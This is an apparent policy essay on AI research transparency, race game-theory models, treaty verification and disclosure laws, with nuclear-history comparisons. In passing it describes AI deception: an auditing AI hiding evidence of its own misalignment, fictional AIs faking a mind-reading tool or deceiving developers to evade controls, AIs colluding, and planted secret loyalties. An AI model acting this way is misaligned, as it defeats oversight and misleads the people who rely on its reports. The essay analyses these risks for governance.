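One benefit would be better scrutiny of safety cases. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a regulator has few staff, may lack expertise, and can be swayed by the companies it regulates. Most technical experts with up-to-date information now work for those companies. Competing companies could check each other and would gladly expose a rival's recklessness, but they all have reasons to resist rules for the whole industry.

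If each reviewer has an independent 2% chance of finding a fatal flaw in a safety case, ten reviewers have an 18% chance of finding it, and 200 have a 98% chance. These numbers are hypothetical, and real experts tend to overlook the same things. Still, most of the gain comes from going from ten reviewers to a few hundred, which governments could do without publication by granting security clearances. Publication would also prevent officials from excluding critics of the official view, because officials wouldn't choose the reviewers.

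Computer security provides a partial precedent. Its researchers have argued for decades against "security by obscurity", the idea that hiding how a system works protects it. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) recounts this argument in a discussion of AI. When a program's code is public, outsiders can find its faults, and the maker can usually fix them. But outsiders might find that an AI is misaligned when nobody knows how to correct its goals, and publishing its algorithms would already have helped others build a similar one.

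The plan would also allow many more people to do alignment research on the latest models. Few people with the skills have access now, since most work at universities, nonprofits or companies behind the frontier. They would need access to both models and compute, and publishing algorithms would help them little. If the price of research compute rises with demand, universities would have to compete with companies that expect to profit from their experiments, unless governments or donors help.

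Verification depends least on the public, because all the options that permit research give American and Chinese auditors enough access to check the treaty. Publication still makes cheating harder, since a company may learn the habits of a small, overworked team of auditors but can't predict what strangers will look for in its logs. But strangers would not find a covert project in an undeclared building, because they would have no logs from it to search.

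AIs would also do most of the searching, because the logs are too long for people to read and too large to leave the site. If the searching AI is misaligned, it can omit evidence of its misalignment. Agent-5 does something similar in *AI 2027* when it builds a false mind-reading tool. Outsiders could use AIs from several companies and compare their answers, which helps as long as the AIs aren't secretly working together.

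With total research transparency, governments would all have the same evidence, but they might still disagree about what to prohibit. A critic of the AI Futures Project, discussing its example of an AI that keeps learning after release, points out that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute, short of the governments destroying each other's data centres.

### What depends on publishing the research

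Disclosure to auditors alone could not reduce the reward for secret breakthroughs. In 2026 many AI researchers agree that readable reasoning helps with safety, but every company has a reason to look for a more efficient alternative before its competitors do. Having to publish any such method immediately would weaken that incentive, because the company would make its own AI harder to monitor and share the gain with everyone else. If it had to tell only the auditors, it would keep its advantage and have a reason to persuade them that the method was less dangerous than it sounded.

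The companies could get the same effect by sharing discoveries only with each other. But those discoveries would be unlikely to stay secret for long, because the plan aims to have dozens of companies in many countries at the frontier.

A reader of the plan objected that a company can still profit from being first, since it may win customers before others copy its method. If a third of algorithmic progress stays inside companies, mostly in large datasets, as the leak estimates suggest, companies would also have reason to get around the rule by competing on that part.

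Publication could also expose secret loyalties. Kokotajlo asked Lawfare's listeners to imagine a chatbot with 100 million American users that quietly promotes its owners' political views or helps their favourite candidate. A company that had to publish its training process would leave evidence that others could find. Government auditors might be too busy to notice the bias, or might share it. Chinese auditors would be less likely to share an American bias, but they might not care about it. This is probably the strongest argument for including the public, because the auditors' own governments may be responsible for the secret loyalties.

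The AI Futures Project thinks total transparency would practically eliminate this danger, which seems too optimistic. Some of the training data would stay in the opaque database, where no human can read it, and a company could plant a loyalty there. Outsiders could still test how the finished AI behaves, but they might miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances, such as a constitutional crisis.

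The last major claim is that publication spreads power. Other companies and countries could use the published algorithms to catch up, and courts and legislatures could see what the most powerful AIs are for. Kokotajlo argues that spreading power among ten companies in one country would not be enough, because that country's government could take over all of them.

Séb Krier, an AI policy writer who used to work for the British government, disputes much of this. The AI Futures Project quotes and answers his objections in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier argues that algorithms have mattered less relative to compute since around 2018, when companies began scaling up compute faster. If so, a country that received the world's best algorithms but had few chips would remain far behind. The plan partly addresses this by letting anyone buy research compute and giving other countries a share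 of new chips.

Krier also warns that the plan gives governments tools of repression, including monitoring devices in data centres and the power to shut down most training compute. The AI Futures Project replies that a president can already take control of an AI company under emergency powers or block its sales with export controls. It thinks the monitoring devices spread power because they let the public and foreign governments see what the American government could see anyway.

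This answers the complaint about surveillance well, but the complaint about power less well, because citizens who see a government abusing its authority over AI still need courts, elections or a free press to stop it. Krier doubts that the Chinese public could watch its regulators as the plan intends. If he is right, the same published evidence would put more pressure on Washington than on Beijing.

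### Safety theatre and other costs

The AI Futures Project admits that total transparency could encourage safety theatre, meaning safety work that companies do for show. A company that tests its AI for deception could not keep an embarrassing result private, so it might choose tests it expects the AI to pass. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and some other companies would see a bad result, so the company would have less reason to avoid tests the AI might fail.

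Outsiders could run the embarrassing tests themselves, since they can buy the same access. This would help with tests they have thought of, but less with an employee's vague suspicion, which the employee might never record in the logs if they knew that competitors and journalists could read them.

The project also expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan. Companies whose main advantage is their algorithms would lose it, and governments seldom want to give a rival useful information. In its reply to Krier, the project accepts that its policies would "dramatically cut AI company profits" compared with an open race. Cotra, who would like the plan to happen, calls it "a very tall order" because it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China.

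The leading companies' proposals are much closer to the 2024 op-ed. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* supports a requirement to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which each describe a particular model. OpenAI wants governments to develop common ways of measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, and to agree on safety standards for when development should slow or stop. Neither proposal involves giving competitors the algorithms.

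Readers of the plan pointed out that nobody can take back a published algorithm, a problem the plan largely overlooks. A government can publish more if filtered transparency turns out to be too secretive, but if total transparency turns out to be a mistake, it can only stop publishing new work. One reader added that newly published techniques might make older AIs dangerous when their weights are already on computers around the world. Securing the weights of new models would not prevent that.

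This is a reason to start with partial transparency, even for someone who expects to want total transparency eventually. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society. A government could introduce such reporting without a treaty, and extend it to more recipients if it worked.

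Cotra expects a more limited system built on independent auditors, and METR is developing methods for one. She is especially keen on placing evaluators inside the companies, where they could follow up on things they happened to notice, which a questionnaire doesn't allow. But if companies kept their current right to redact, the evaluators would still need permission to tell anyone else what they found.

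## Can more openness make a race more dangerous?

It can in several formal models. If two rivals learn that they are almost level, each has a reason to cut its safety work and finish first. But people use the word "transparency" for at least four different things, and this result concerns only the first of them:

- **Capabilities:** others know how powerful a developer's AI is, and therefore who leads and by how much.
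- **Methods:** others know how the developer built it.
- **Safety evidence:** others can see the tests, incidents and safety cases.
- **Intentions:** others know what the developer or government plans to do, and can check whether it keeps its word.

In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo mainly discloses safety evidence, while the Chinese spy at OpenBrain passes on methods. Total research transparency would disclose all four kinds of information.

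### Two teams that know each other's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

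A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *µ*, sets how much skill matters relative to skipping precautions. If *µ* is 2, the best possible team is two points ahead of the worst, while dropping every precaution gains a team only one point.

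The next step is to find the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

| Whose capability a team knows | Safety level in equilibrium (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's, not even its own | *µ* / (*en*) |
| Only its own (private information) | *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's (public information) | For the leading team, its lead over the second team, divided by *e* |

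Suppose an American team has a capability of 1.5 and a Chinese team has 1.3, with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1. If each team knows only its own capability, the formula sets its safety level at half that, so the Americans choose 0.75 and the Chinese 0.65. The Americans win 0.75 to 0.65, with a 25% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the Americans know they lead by only 0.2, so they choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

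The Americans give up so much safety because the Chinese team could drop every precaution and score 1.3. The Americans can match that score only at a safety level of 0.2 or lower. With less enmity, the Chinese team would concede sooner. To catch an American team that chooses safety *s*, it would have to accept a safety level of *s* − 0.2. It would rather lose if winning at that level is worth less to it than an American win, which it values at (1 − *e*)*s*. With enmity *e* = 0.5, the two values are equal at *s* = 0.4, so the Americans can double their safety level to 0.4.

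When the gap is wide, public knowledge helps. If the Chinese team's capability is only 0.3, the Americans can see that they will win even with every precaution, and the chance of disaster falls from 25% to zero. To find out which effect is larger overall, one has to average over all the capabilities the teams might have. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, *µ* and enmity | No information | Private | Public |
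|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team then gains little by lowering its safety. In the top row, a team that lowers its safety by 0.1 becomes 5 percentage points more likely to win. But its AI also becomes 10 points more likely to fail in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

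"Racing to the Precipice" suggested in 2013 that real developers were close to this state, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now test their models constantly, so the realistic comparison is between private and public information. Making the information public raises the risk in the top row, lowers it when enmity is 0.5, and makes almost no difference in the other two rows.

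With public information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. Halving the range of capabilities, from *µ* = 2 to *µ* = 1, has the same effect. Publishing methods could do both, by helping more developers reach the frontier and narrowing the gaps between them. On these numbers, a government should worry more about publishing methods than about revealing how capable its AI is.

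### When luck matters

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, even by a hair, which makes a narrow lead extremely valuable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores of *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

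Whether public information makes a race safer can depend on how much luck decides the winner. In the plotted case, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. When luck largely decides the race, two states that can see they are level gain little by cutting corners, so both keep most of their precautions. With private information, a weak state still suspects that it is behind and takes risks to catch up. As decisiveness rises, extra speed adds more to a state's chance of winning, and the states that know they are level cut their precautions the most.

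Publicity may do little harm even in a decisive race. If luck plays no part, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether information is private or public, using the same enmity and range of capabilities as in that plot.

Nobody has measured the decisiveness of a race to superintelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will believe it is high when they expect research to be fast and its results certain. American officials in *AI 2027* expect something like this by October 2027, so an exact public comparison of Agent-4 with DeepCent's best model could make both sides take more risks. The same comparison would probably do less harm several years earlier, while researchers still disagree about which approach will work. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress, because states misled by it will cut safety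 for very little gain.

In their basic model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When the loser's precautions matter too, the risk rises regardless of what the states know, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. *AI 2027* is closer to this second version, because in its slowdown ending DeepCent-2 finishes behind Safer-4 but is still dangerous enough to bargain for a share of space.

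Neither model allows rivals to make agreements, which matter a great deal for openness. A state that discovers its rival is equally advanced might propose a treaty instead of speeding up, but the states in both models can only choose how many precautions to take. The results therefore apply to an open race and have little bearing on the inspected slowdown in *AI 2040*.

### Enough openness to verify a treaty

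A treaty requires transparency of intentions, since each party has to see that the other is keeping its promise. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections thorough enough to show this often reveal too much else.

In their model, one state could arm secretly while another monitors it. Let *τ* be the chance that the monitoring state detects a violation. Below some minimum, *τ*min, cheating is worthwhile. The minimum is higher if the cheater could finish quickly or would gain a large advantage. More intrusive inspections raise *τ*, but they also reveal military secrets. Above some maximum, *τ*max, the monitoring state would do better to exploit those secrets, by attacking or arming, than to keep the treaty. The two states can therefore agree on inspections only if

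*τ*min ≤ *τ*max

A treaty needs no inspections if spies and satellites can already detect enough cheating. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. This is surprising because people usually blame distrust when arms control fails. In Coe and Vaynman's account, inspections can overcome distrust, provided the inspected state can tolerate what else inspectors would learn.

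They test the idea on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, for instance, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not aircraft, because verifying those limits would have required inspectors in factories. The theory also explains why a state might turn inspectors away when it has no forbidden weapons. Iraq did so partly to protect Saddam Hussein from a coup, and American officials took its refusal as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

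Data centres are large and hard to hide, which makes a treaty easier to verify. But a data centre that serves customers may look much like one that trains a new AI, so inspectors have to get closer to it than they would to a battleship. The information they might learn by accident depends on what they are there to check.

| Inspectors' task | Access they need | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
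| Count the chips | Visits and cameras | How to sabotage the power supply or cooling |
| Check that the chips only run existing models | Monitoring devices on the chips or their connections | What customers do, including armed forces and intelligence agencies |
| Judge whether a new AI is within the agreed limits | The model, its tests and its training records | Algorithmic secrets, and perhaps a way to steal the weights |

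The last task discloses the most information, and Plan A depends on it from 2030 onwards. A full halt would mostly need the first two, an advantage that people debating the two plans tend to overlook.

Governments can make inspections less revealing by keeping military computing out of the buildings where companies train AIs, or by using instruments that show only whether the treaty is being followed. For a 1987 missile treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A third party could also inspect and report only violations, if both governments trusted it to be impartial.

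Publishing the research would ease the problem too, because inspectors can't steal algorithms that everyone already has. This argument for total research transparency doesn't depend on public debate. The weights, customers' data and the buildings' weak points would still need protection.

A free press already reports much of what inspectors would see in the United States, and private companies own the data centres. In a more secretive state, inspectors could learn about corruption, the economy or quarrels within the government. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the same inspections would probably harm Beijing more than Washington, even if both governments meant to comply.

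### Which game are the two countries playing?

How much verification a treaty needs also depends on what each country would gain by cheating. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the usual reason for recommending a race, which is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded, losing control of the AI would be catastrophic, and the few people in command of it could overthrow their own democracy. Each country should then prefer mutual restraint to winning the race alone.

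Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, where each player wants to cooperate if the other does. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does. The table shows the United States' payoffs in each game, and China's mirror them. The trust dilemma numbers come from Katzke and Futerman, and for that game the table takes the lone racer's payoff to be 2 and the lone cooperator's to be 0, as their argument requires. The prisoner's dilemma numbers are the same, except that the lone racer's payoff is a hypothetical 12.

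| | Trust dilemma: China holds back | Trust dilemma: China races | Prisoner's dilemma: China holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: China races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| US races | 2 | 1 | 12 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then the better choice if

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which is true if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Rough verification could provide that much confidence, and a country that had it would have no reason to cheat. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. They even suggest that its main role would be to establish some initial trust, which would then grow as both countries kept the treaty.

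In the prisoner's dilemma, reliable news that China is holding back gives the United States a reason to race. Verification helps there only by making cheating worse than holding back. Suppose inspectors would detect a secret American project with probability *d*, early enough for China to join the race and reduce the American payoff to 1. Cheating would then bring 12(1 − *d*) + *d* on average, which is less than the 10 from mutual restraint if *d* is above 18%. If winning alone were worth 100 instead of 12, *d* would have to be above 91%.

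Katzke and Futerman make a good case that a well-informed, cautious government would be in a trust dilemma. They say less about a government that disagrees with them about the dangers. A president who expects alignment to be easy and China to back down may prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. If Kokotajlo is right that China's leaders don't take loss of control very seriously, Beijing could be in a prisoner's dilemma while Washington is in a trust dilemma.

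Safety evidence could make winning alone less attractive if it convincingly showed that nobody can control the AI. Inspections change only what each government expects the other to do. In a prisoner's dilemma with a very large prize, even the most thorough practical inspections may not be enough, so governments might have to share safety evidence before a treaty becomes possible.

In a trust dilemma, each side's choice still depends on what it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. The government considers both outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspectors could convince it that the chance of China building was only 5%, it would do better to wait.

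### The case for secret methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for much more secrecy. He wants to protect both model weights and algorithmic secrets, but in 2024 he argued that protecting the secrets was more urgent because companies were already discovering the methods that would lead to human-level AI. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that these secrets could be worth as much to the United States as 10 to 100 times more compute.

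Aschenbrenner also presents secrecy as a safety measure. He argues that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, while one or two months would leave none. He most fears the theft of an AI that can do AI research, just before it starts to improve itself. China could use the stolen AI to start its own rapid improvement, forcing both countries to race. Weak security would also give superintelligence to Russia, Iran, North Korea and possibly terrorists, who could ignore its safeguards.

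He proposes putting all research staff in secure rooms, cutting data centres off from outside networks and requiring several people to approve any code before it runs. He thinks companies could not do this without the government, and that none wants to accept the delay alone. But he considers even a 10% slowdown worthwhile for the country, since it would keep 90% of its speed and stop giving away the results.

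The race models support part of this argument. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a larger lead allows more precautions. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, gives another reason for keeping methods secret. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use the technology unless it catches up, and published methods could help it do so.

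But a lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it for safety. The team in the model does so because it knows the exact odds of disaster and gains nothing by winning faster. In the race ending, OpenBrain is two months ahead at the October vote and doesn't use that lead to slow down. Kokotajlo gave up on secrecy because he no longer expects real companies to behave better. Strict security may also hamper the safety work that the lead is supposed to make time for. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong post, warns that protection against determined states would greatly slow safety research along with other research.

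Katzke and Futerman add that secrecy could fail in two ways. If Chinese spies get through, China keeps up and the American lead disappears. If they don't, China may see the American project as a threat it can't match and attack it. Hiding the whole project would be very hard, because its data centres and electricity use would be visible from outside. China could therefore learn that the United States was close to superintelligence without learning how to build it, and that is when it would be most tempted to attack.

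*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that treating AI as a contest for national security helps create the dangerous world he describes. This objection is stronger against his talk of a decisive race than against guarding model weights. A government that wanted a treaty would still have to keep superintelligence from terrorists, and even *AI 2040* keeps the weights secured.

### What Bostrom would publish

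Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, assesses several kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He considers sharing safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't give away much else. He generally welcomes openness about goals and about who controls a project. He finds the effects of openness about capabilities mixed, and he worries most about publishing scientific ideas and code late in a race.

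His main concern is that published methods narrow the gap between competitors. Suppose developers can finish the safety controls only after the rest of the AI works, and need six more months to do it. A developer with a one-year lead can wait, but one with a one-month lead would lose the race to someone less careful by waiting. The same is true if safety makes an AI less effective. Only a leader with plenty of time could accept a safe AI that ran a hundred times more slowly.

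In Steven Veld's variant of *AI 2027*, AIs from many developers keep each other in check. Bostrom points out that AIs built on the same published code may all share the same flaw, which could weaken that check. Veld's story avoids this because Elaris keeps its AI's reasoning readable for longer than its rivals do. Under total research transparency, companies might copy each other's training methods, including the mistakes.

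Openness also has benefits that the race models leave out. Developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they quickly find out when an AI can't do something but may not notice that it is dangerous. Outsiders' input should therefore improve safety more than capability. Outsiders may also care more about the public interest than a company's staff do.

Bostrom also argues that credible promises to share the benefits of AI could reduce enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving enmity lowers the risk from 67% to 42% when information is public and *µ* is 1. A country might accept a smaller lead if its rival would then mind losing less. But publishing an algorithm doesn't give other countries chips, so publication alone would reduce enmity less than a binding agreement to share compute or income would.

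A developer could also publish early, when most of its ideas would spread anyway, and stop when a race became close. But Bostrom points out that if others know the developer can stop publishing, they have little reason to rely on its promise to share.

### Which results apply to which kind of transparency

The models and arguments conflict less than they seem to, because most of them concern different kinds of information.

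| Kind | How it can make a race safer | How it can make a race more dangerous | Who needs the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A clear leader can slow down, and governments can prepare | In a decisive race, near-equals cut safety once they know how close they are | Governments, and the public in broad terms |
| Methods | Outsiders can study the AI, and inspectors have less to steal | More developers reach the frontier, leads shrink, and dangerous techniques spread | Trusted researchers and auditors |
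| Safety evidence | Leaders who learn of a danger have less reason to want to win alone | It can reveal capabilities and methods | Rival governments, experts and the public |
| Intentions | Each country can hold back if it knows the other will | Inspections can expose military secrets | The parties to a treaty, or a third party they trust |

The formal warning about information therefore does not directly apply to publishing safety evidence or verifying a promise. Aschenbrenner's warning applies mainly to methods and weights. Most of the public's interest is in safety evidence and intentions, which Bostrom also considers the safest things to disclose.

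In practice, information about an AI's safety is hard to separate from information about its capabilities. A safety case for why an AI can't escape has to describe what the AI can do. If OpenBrain had announced in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself, China would have learned how advanced Agent-2 was, which might have made stealing it more attractive. The anonymous reporting that Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024 would limit this problem.

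Each kind of openness also comes in degrees. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers release model weights in tiers, with more access for models they have shown to be safe. A country can also share selected methods in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A public database, by contrast, gives the same methods to countries that have promised nothing.

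Total research transparency includes both the safest and the most dangerous kinds of disclosure. While Plan A's treaty holds, the danger is limited because regulators control how fast anyone may use a new method. If the treaty collapsed, both countries would have the same algorithms and know it. The United States would still have more compute, and much would depend on whether that lead was large enough for it to feel safe slowing down.

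## Has public knowledge changed decisions about AI or nuclear weapons so far?

Public knowledge has changed some decisions about nuclear weapons. The clearest example is the decision to stop testing bombs in the open air. For AI, it has led to disclosure laws and a lot of political attention, but it hasn't yet slowed the race.

Nobody scripted these outcomes, which is an advantage over *AI 2027*, but history also ran only once. Suppose publicity raises the chance of a decision from *s*₀ to *s*₁ and never makes it less likely. If the decision then happens, the chance that it would not have happened without the publicity is

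(*s*₁ − *s*₀) / *s*₁

If a treaty had a 20% chance of being signed without protests and a 40% chance with them, and it was signed after protests, there is a 50% chance that it would not have been signed without them. Historians can see that the protests came first. They disagree mostly about the chance of a treaty without protests (*s*₀), which depends on everything else that was happening at the time.

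### Bohr's "open world"

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, and the British government told him about the secret project to build an atomic bomb. In July 1944 he wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt, who discussed it with him at length that August. Bohr argued that without an agreement to control the bomb, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from it. He wanted the Americans and British to approach their allies, including the Soviet Union, before the bomb was ready. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he warned that a late offer would look like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept.

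In September 1944, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill instead agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Soviet spies were already inside the project, so the secrecy hid it more effectively from the American public and most of Congress than from Stalin.

Bohr tried again privately in 1948, suggesting that the United States offer the Soviet Union full mutual openness. He thought the offer would do good even if Moscow refused, because refusal would suggest that Moscow lacked confidence in its own cause. He made his case publicly in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), where he printed passages from the earlier memoranda and called for "an open world", in which people everywhere would know about social conditions, technical enterprises and military preparations in every country.

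Bohr's letter had no visible effect on either government. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, President Truman had announced work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and the Korean War began 16 days after the letter's date. The Soviet public could hardly have joined the debate Bohr wanted, since the letter first appeared in Russian 35 years later (Suvorov, 1985, *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*).

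Bohr's proposal resembles total research transparency, but nobody tried it, so its failure doesn't show that openness would have failed. The episode does show that an eminent scientist with inside knowledge and a good argument may achieve nothing if neither government wants what he proposes and no large movement supports him. Bohr also noticed the problem that Coe and Vaynman later modeled. He wrote that openness would require bigger changes from countries building new societies "in temporary seclusion", by which he clearly meant the Soviet Union and its allies.

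Kokotajlo said in the interview by Rodriguez and Cox that nuclear weapons are much less dangerous to the country that owns them than AI will be, and that a president could not realistically use them to become a dictator. If he is right, the leader of an AI race has selfish reasons for restraint that Truman lacked. Those reasons influence a government only if it believes them, and public evidence might help convince it.

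### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat. The crew became ill, and one of them died. Over the next few years, scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. Thousands of scientists signed a petition against testing, and parents protested in many countries.

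The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 but resumed in 1961 and 1962. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Publicity was one of several possible causes of the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and US officials hoped a ban would make it harder for China to build a bomb. But the treaty closely matches the public's complaint, since it banned the tests that spread fallout and allowed the rest. Kennedy also needed public support to get the treaty through the Senate, so his administration worked with a citizens' committee that campaigned for it. The Senate approved it 80 to 19.

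The ban left out underground tests because the two countries could not agree on how to verify that they had stopped. Each country could detect open-air tests from a distance but could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Public pressure helped make both governments want a ban, but it could not settle how to verify a complete one.

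Protests against nuclear testing faded once the fallout declined. The United States carried out more tests after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. So public alarm removed the fallout, which people could measure in milk, but the arms race continued out of public view. Something similar could happen with AI if public anger leads to strict rules for the products people use and none for the models that companies run internally.

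### The nuclear freeze and its historians

Around 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race* cites a Gallup poll of September 1981 in which 70% of Americans called nuclear war a real possibility and 30% rated its chances as good or certain. In 1982 nine states, 275 city governments and 446 town meetings passed resolutions for a freeze. According to Outrider, an American nonprofit, 18 million people voted on the question that year, and 60% of them were in favour.

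President Reagan opposed the freeze and wanted to build up American forces before negotiating. His administration still began talks on missiles in Europe in November 1981 and on long-range weapons in June 1982.

In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), which also covers the test ban, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examines whether protest influenced such decisions. He says a movement can affect policy by making politicians afraid of losing votes, by helping members of the elite who oppose the president join forces, or by giving ideas or arguments to officials who already want a change. He concludes that activism helped bring American governments into negotiations.

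Evidence from the Reagan years supports all three. The ballots gave politicians a reason to worry about votes. In Congress, opponents of the president held up money for the MX missile in December 1982. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) calls this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Wittner) recounts how administration officials disagreed sharply in early 1981 about whether to resume talks on European missiles. West European leaders, who faced huge protests at home, were pressing for the talks, which strengthened the officials who wanted them.

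The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the movement a good deal of credit, arguing that the Reagan administration adapted its arms control policy to the antinuclear mood despite opposing the campaign for a nuclear freeze. Reagan's officials lobbied fiercely against freeze resolutions, and in November 1982 the president alleged that "Soviet agents" had instigated the campaign. One conservative organiser complained at the time that the peace movement had co-opted the administration, though Wittner thinks this was an exaggeration.

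Other historians give more weight to Reagan, who hated nuclear weapons and might have negotiated anyway, or to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and made concessions that no earlier Soviet leader had offered. Others credit the American build-up, and some take a middle position. According to a 2018 review in the journal *Essays in History*, William Knoblauch's book *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* neither claims that protest forced Reagan into arms control against his will nor dismisses the activists as ineffective.

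Much of this disagreement disappears when each decision is considered separately. The movement probably brought forward the start of talks, because the administration said openly that it wanted to rearm first and had no other obvious reason to hurry. The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control*, an article from the time, said that antinuclear feeling in Europe had compelled an early start. The case is weaker that the movement helped bring about the 1987 treaty abolishing the European missiles, because by then it had shrunk and the Soviet leadership had changed. The freeze itself never happened. American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983, and a year later Reagan won 49 states against a party whose platform endorsed the freeze.

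Forsberg's proposal asked both countries to stop, an approach that campaigners on AI could copy. Supporters didn't have to accept that the rival would pull ahead, so Reagan's officials had to argue that even a mutual halt would be bad for America. It is harder to convince the public of that than to convince them that a one-sided halt would be bad.

### What AI companies have to disclose

California and New York have passed laws that make AI companies disclose some of their safety work, and the European Union has a code of practice for the same purpose. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

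| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Each large developer's safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same as in California | Summaries, where these help to reduce risks |
| What only officials see | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Full frameworks and model reports, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
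| Internal models | Developers send officials summaries of the risks | Much the same as in California | Developers assess risks during development, but most duties start when a model reaches the EU market |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on the most serious risks | No special protection beyond general labour law | Signatories promise not to retaliate, and EU whistleblower law applies from August 2026 |
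| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

SB 53 would have made some difference in *AI 2027*. The law's list of serious incidents includes an AI deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour. Agent-4 would probably qualify. OpenBrain would then have had 15 days to tell California's emergency office, and if it had said the evidence was too weak, its safety researchers could have gone to the state's attorney general instead of a newspaper. The public still would not have known about the incident, because the law keeps these reports confidential.

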